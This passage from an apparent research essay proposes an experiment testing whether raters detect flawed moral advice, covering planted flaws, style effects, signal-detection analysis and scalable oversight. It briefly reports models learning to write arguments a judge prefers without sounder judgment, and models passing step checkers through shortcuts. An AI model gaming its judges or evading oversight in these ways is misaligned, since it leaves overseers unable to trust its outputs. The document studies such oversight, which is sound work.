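No person rated the trained model's arguments. The researchers had compared the judge with people only on arguments by human writers, so it is unknown whether people would find the new arguments more convincing than the old ones, or whether the new ones are sounder. The benchmarks tested the model on other tasks, so it could have become worse at fables while its arguments about *Les Misérables* became sounder. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained only one size of model, though two variants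 of the training produced the same split between consistency and the other measures. Their experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to write arguments a judge prefers without getting better at moral judgment.

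## An experiment that combines the designs

None of the studies described so far varied reasoning, style, verdict and expertise together, and nobody appears to have done so elsewhere. An experiment that did could show whether raters notice unsound moral reasoning or respond to something else. Researchers have already used most of the parts of the design proposed here.

### The four factors

The experiment compares sound with flawed reasoning, plain with polished style, verdicts the rater accepts with verdicts she rejects, and expert with lay raters. Crossing these gives 16 combinations. The experimenters control reasoning and style by writing the texts. They cannot assign opinions, but they can ask raters for their opinions in advance and choose each rater's texts to match.

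*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a similar method. It had four replies to each dilemma, combining each of two decisions with each of two values, and used a 21-item questionnaire to determine which decision a participant's values favoured. Asking participants about the dilemma itself would be more direct, since someone who values kindness may still think that Nadia should go to the coast.

Both verdicts have to be defensible, or every text for one of them would be flawed. Nadia's original problem is too one-sided, because her neighbour loses his appointment if she goes. If a volunteer driver from the hospital could take him, but he was frightened of travelling with strangers, reasonable people could disagree. A pilot study would have to confirm that they do, because otherwise too few raters would reject the popular verdict.

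### One clean text and four flawed copies

A recent audit in mathematics is a good model for the texts. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested language models that judge whether a solution's reasoning is valid. They took 720 correctly answered solutions and made four corrupted copies of each. Three models then judged all 3,600 texts. The table shows how often they accepted each version:

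| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer carried through the solution | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges barely reacted to damaged reasoning if the final answer was right. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were also more lenient when the wrong answer ran through the whole solution, although that version contains more errors. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, which an experiment with only one type of flawed copy could not have revealed.

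For Nadia's revised problem, the clean text in favour of the coast might be:

> Go to the coast. You have had a hard month and need a rest. Your neighbour turned down another lift because of your promise, so you still have to make sure he gets to the hospital. A volunteer driver can take him. He is frightened of strangers, so arrange for them to talk on the phone before Saturday.

Each flawed copy changes one sentence and keeps the verdict:

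| Flaw | New sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "How he gets there is no longer your problem." (replaces the sentence about the driver) | The text has just said that she must make sure he gets there. |
| Unsupported step | "He is frightened of strangers, but the drivers are volunteers, so he will be happy to go." | A volunteer can still be a stranger. |
| Invented fact | "He is frightened of strangers, but he knows this driver from earlier appointments." | Nothing in the case supports this. |
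| Omission | "Ring the hospital today to book one, and tell him when to expect the car." | The text ignores his fear, which might stop him getting into the car. |

The omission is a flaw by the advice's own assumptions, since the text accepts that Nadia must get him to the hospital. Raters would see the facts of the case. The text in favour of keeping the promise would have matching flaws, and the fact it omits could be Nadia's exhaustion.

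Each type of flaw should also range from blatant to subtle. Otherwise, a low hit rate for omissions might only mean that the experimenters chose subtle ones. Two contradictory sentences could be side by side or at opposite ends of a longer text, or the contradiction could depend on a word that changes its meaning. As in the mathematics audit, experimenters can mention some invented facts only once and build others into the rest of the advice. Raters who compare the text with the case should flag the built-in facts at least as often as the isolated ones, while raters who only look for internal conflict may flag them less often.

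Some of the subtle flaws should look like strengths. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,858 pairs of experiment plans and asked them to choose between the published design and a copy with one planted flaw. The models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific or conventional, or because it disclosed a defect. An invented detail about the driver's first-aid training could make advice look thorough in the same way.

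### Changing the style without changing the case

The experimenters would first decide on the claims in each text, including its flaw, and then write a plain and a polished version of equal length, using the rewriting checks for matched styles. Ebadian and colleagues likewise planned each flaw before editing any prose, so that the change would affect the method rather than the style. Their median edit changed only 2 per cent of the text.

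Even a faithful rewrite can affect moral judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, while trying to keep each moral conflict the same. Four language models, all since superseded, judged the originals and the altered versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which was within the range that verdicts varied when the models judged the same post again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts.

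The polished advice should therefore keep addressing Nadia as "you", and every rater should read the same description of her problem. The rewriter should also avoid adding claims about what other people think, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that such claims shifted verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's altered posts and found the central conflict intact in all 100, though only 94 per cent passed every check. An experiment on advice would use far fewer texts, so reviewers could check them all.

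### Flaws from real advice

Some texts should contain flaws from real model output instead of planted ones. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave four language models 100 everyday dilemmas and asked them to think step by step. Depending on the model, 15 to 31 per cent of the outputs named at most one person with something at stake, and 50 to 72 per cent expressed no uncertainty before recommending an action.

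These are good places to look for flaws, but not every such output is flawed. Some decisions affect only one person, and an adviser's certainty is sometimes justified. In one of their examples, a project manager has to decide whether to compromise on quality after a crucial colleague falls seriously ill. The ordinary output mentioned only the colleague, but with a more structured prompt, the same model also considered the team and the customers. Checkers would have to decide whether considering the people left out could change the recommendation.

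The experimenters would then make the clean control by repairing the flaw with the smallest possible edit. They could not use the structured prompt's outputs, because those were five to seven times as long.

### Checking the flaws blind

Checkers should read clean and flawed texts in random order without knowing which is which, say whether each contains a flaw, and identify any flaw they find. Even careful construction leaves mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues used several automatic checks, but human validators still judged only an estimated 86 per cent of their pairs valid. If 14 per cent of the planted flaws in a moral experiment were not flaws, a perfect rater would flag only 86 per cent of the texts meant to be flawed.

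The checkers' own opinions could also affect what they find. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* required annotators to identify each reply's intended decision and value at least 85 per cent of the time, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points between those who shared the value and those who did not. The same rule would work for checking flaws. If people who favour the coast miss the omission far more often than people who favour keeping the promise, the omission is too contentious to use. That comparison needs more checkers than the roughly five who judged each reply in the study.

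### What the raters do

The order of the tasks matters because a question about errors can change how people read.

1. About a week before the main session, raters read the dilemmas without advice and say what each person should do, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. In the main session, they read one text about each of 16 dilemmas. After each text they rate the advice from 1 to 7 and answer the question from the first session again. Nobody has mentioned errors.
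3. After the last text, they learn that some of the advice is flawed. They read the texts again in a new order, say whether each has a flaw, and mark the faulty sentence or name what is missing.

Software assigns each rater two texts for every combination of reasoning, style and agreement with her earlier opinion. She never sees two versions of the same advice, since comparing them would reveal the edit. One extra group judges the dilemmas twice without reading advice, which shows how much opinions drift on their own. Another skips the ratings and goes straight to the question about flaws, in case people are reluctant to criticise advice they have just praised.

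The dilemmas must also rotate between the sound and flawed conditions. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India, which showed everyone one set of headlines before an online game and another set afterwards, reported that the game made players better at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants and found no improvement, so the second set in the earlier study may have been easier.

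They also show how to measure detection from ordinary ratings. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a rater scores a randomly chosen sound text above a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. Suppose somebody rates three sound texts 6, 5 and 4 and three flawed ones 5, 3 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs, the sound text scores higher in seven, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. Experimenters can therefore measure whether raters distinguish sound from flawed advice before asking them to look for flaws.

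### How many raters

Suppose first that each rater judges one text. The number needed in each of two groups is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the flagging rates for flawed and clean texts and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the rates that Park and colleagues found for omissions and clean texts, 39.4 and 15.5 per cent, this gives

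n = (1.237 + 0.511)² / 0.239² = 53.5

or 54 raters per group after rounding up. A subtler flaw might raise flagging only from 15.5 to 22 per cent:

| Flawed texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | d′ | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4% | 15.5% | 0.75 | 54 |
| 22% | 15.5% | 0.24 | 565 |

The smaller gap needs about ten times as many raters, mostly because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

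Testing whether something changes detection takes even more raters. Suppose the gap is 23.9 points for verdicts that raters reject and half that for verdicts they accept, with 15.5 per cent of clean texts flagged in both cases. By a similar calculation, the experiment would need 385 raters in each of four groups, or 1,540 in total, compared with 108 to establish the original gap.

Asking each rater to judge 16 texts makes the experiment more practical. A thousand lay raters would make 8,000 judgments of flawed texts. For each combination of style and level of agreement, that gives 500 judgments of each of the four types of flaw, along with 2,000 judgments of clean texts. This should be enough to detect the smaller gap. A hundred experts would make only 50 judgments of each type of flaw and 200 of clean texts per combination, which is enough to detect a gap like the one for omissions but not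 a subtle one.

These figures assume that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person are not. The experimenters should use pilot data to simulate the full design before settling on a number. They also shouldn't rank individual raters, because with eight flawed and eight clean texts, one person's d′ has a standard error of at least 0.6.

### How many texts

More raters cannot make up for too few texts. If the only omission in the experiment were the neighbour's fear of strangers, a million raters would show precisely how many people notice that omission, but little about omissions in general. Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few examples also makes it unclear what an experiment has measured. For example, raters might criticise the text because they pity the neighbour, rather than because they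 noticed the omission.

Suppose omissions raise flagging by 6.5 points on average, but the increase varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten dilemmas, the average increase has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many raters take part. The experiment would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take more than 40 dilemmas. Forty-eight would be a reasonable minimum. With two verdicts, two styles and five versions of the reasoning for each dilemma, the experiment would need 960 texts, plus those with natural flaws.

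In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten well-chosen items can be more than enough in many experiments, and that researchers should worry more about whether each item works for the intended reason. He reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret transgression if it was intentional. The average effect was clear, but only 11 of the 20 pairs of stories showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, and participants may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

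The experimenters should follow his advice and show the results for each of the 48 dilemmas. But ten dilemmas would be too few here, because the aim is to estimate how well raters detect flaws in general, not just to show that some flaws are detectable.

### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The experimenters should publish their interpretation of each possible pattern before collecting data. These invented results show four ways in which style could matter or fail to matter:

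| Plain texts flagged (flawed, clean) | Polished texts flagged (flawed, clean) | d′ (plain, polished) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, 31% | 69%, 31% | 1.0, 1.0 | Raters detect flaws, whatever the style. |
| 69%, 31% | 50%, 16% | 1.0, 1.0 | Polish makes raters less ready to flag anything. |
| 69%, 31% | 50%, 31% | 1.0, 0.5 | Polish hides flaws. |
| 31%, 31% | 16%, 16% | 0, 0 | Raters respond to style and do not detect flaws. |

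In the second row, style affects only response bias, while in the third it also reduces sensitivity. Agreement effects have the same patterns, with rejected and accepted verdicts in place of plain and polished texts. If the raters who skipped the ratings flagged more of both the flawed and the clean texts but had the same d′, the difference would be response bias caused by the procedure.

Raw gaps between flagging rates can mislead, which is one reason Trippas and colleagues used signal detection models to analyse responses to logic puzzles. A rater with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 might flag 69 per cent of flawed texts and 31 per cent of clean ones when she rejects the verdict, but 16 per cent and 2 per cent when she accepts it. The gap falls from 38 percentage points to 14, although her sensitivity has not changed.

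Even d′ cannot show why she flags less often. She might need stronger evidence before criticising a verdict she likes, or all arguments for it, sound or flawed, might seem stronger to her. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* explains that both accounts can fit the same data. The experimenters should report an agreement effect without claiming to know what causes it.

To claim general detection, researchers could require a d′ reliably above 0.25 for both styles and for both accepted and rejected verdicts. Most hits should also come with a correct explanation. Ebadian and colleagues ran a similar check on pairs where a model had chosen the sound plan in only one of the two presentation orders. A second model compared the first model's explanation with a description of the planted flaw. Over 86 per cent of the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw.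 Checkers should also read complaints about clean texts, in case a rater has found a flaw that everyone else missed.

Raters might have a high d′ when asked about flaws but an AUC close to 0.5 in their earlier ratings. This would mean that they can find flaws when asked, but either don't find them unprompted or don't care enough to lower their ratings. If the ratings did separate the texts but belief change did not, flawed advice would be changing people's beliefs even though they rated it lower.

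### Moral theory in the choice of flaws

Critics could object that the experimenters' moral theory determines what counts as a flaw. Suppose a text tells Nadia that she promised and that this settles the matter. A utilitarian might say the text omits the consequences, while someone who thinks promises must always be kept would find nothing missing. If the experimenters labelled the text flawed, the second reader would get a lower hit rate for disagreeing with them.

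Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) offer a partial answer in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They identify the kind of argument a model has made, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and ask the model the critical questions for that kind. Other models then judge whether the claims in its defence are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Utilitarian and duty-based arguments can both do well. Here, the text about promises would have to explain why Nadia's case is not an exception to the rule, but it would not have to become utilitarian.

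Judging whether the reasons are sufficient brings back moral disagreement, because someone has to decide how much exhaustion justifies breaking a promise. The two judge models agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, but the failures were concentrated on sufficiency, and two models with similar training may share moral assumptions.

Omissions are again the hardest case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that leaving a relevant consideration out of an open-ended answer does not show incompetence, because good moral reasoning organises considerations instead of listing as many as possible. This is another reason to count only omissions that matter on the advice's own assumptions, and to report them separately from contradictions and invented facts. This restriction makes the test fairer but also narrower, since an adviser who consistently gave no weight to animal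 suffering could pass it, however mistaken that was.

### Flaws of an unfamiliar kind

Success on four known types of flaw may not extend to others. The experimenters can test this by training some raters on contradictions and invented facts, then testing all raters on a type left out of the training. If training raises d′ only for the practised types, the raters have learned to recognise particular mistakes, not to judge moral reasoning better in general.

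Unequal treatment would be a good unfamiliar type, because raters who had practised only on single texts would never have seen it. It also occurs naturally. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that language models often failed to apply the same moral framework consistently to closely related cases, with an inconsistency rate of 78 per cent in the most extreme settings.

Even this type is unfamiliar only to the raters, since the experimenters had to think of it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a flaw that a search for ordinary errors can miss. Some models solved difficult science problems with shortcuts such as bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Every step can be correct even though the model has not done the analysis that the problem was meant to test. When the researchers used a checker for faulty steps to find such shortcuts, only about 42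 per cent of the solutions it flagged contained one.

A moral adviser could avoid the real question in the same way, by correctly working out what would upset the fewest people on Saturday without considering what Nadia owes her neighbour. Fresh samples of real advice would help uncover such flaws, especially if experts read them without a list of error types. No finite set of tests can rule out a kind of flaw that nobody has recognised yet, so the conclusion should cover only the types tested and how well detection carried over between them.

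### Reasoning beyond the rater's ability

Raters might also judge reasoning well at their own level but fail on anything more sophisticated. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found that judge models miss shortcuts in problems that are too hard for them, so most of their remaining errors are misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues studied four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and that oversight succeeded less often in all four as the stronger system improved.

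One way to study this is "sandwiching", described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts use or supervise a model that is better than they are at some task, and experts who are better than the model check the result. In ethics it is less clear who should count as the experts, since philosophers have not reliably outperformed other people in studies of moral judgment.

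Experimenters could instead create the gap with time and information. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital on which patients should get scarce appointments, based on 60 pages of records. Raters get ten minutes with the advice and the records, while checkers get a week. The checkers can find out whether the advice ignored a patient or misreported her condition, even if they are no wiser than the raters. Varying the raters' time would show how quickly d′ falls as the gap widens.

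The same experiment could test whether assistance helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites evidence that model-written criticism helps people find flaws but sometimes points to flaws that don't exist. Assistance could therefore raise both hits and false alarms.

The hospital case involves a shortage of time, which is different from a shortage of ability. A future adviser might use moral arguments that no person could assess in a week or a year, and the hospital results would be weak evidence about those arguments.

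Missed flaws could also easily be mistaken for progress. If raters flagged 40 per cent of an older model's advice and 15 per cent of a newer model's, the newer model might reason better, or its flaws might be harder to see. Experimenters can investigate by planting flaws of known difficulty in both models' advice. If raters catch fewer of the planted flaws in the newer model's advice while their false-alarm rate stays the same, missed flaws may explain at least part of the apparent improvement.
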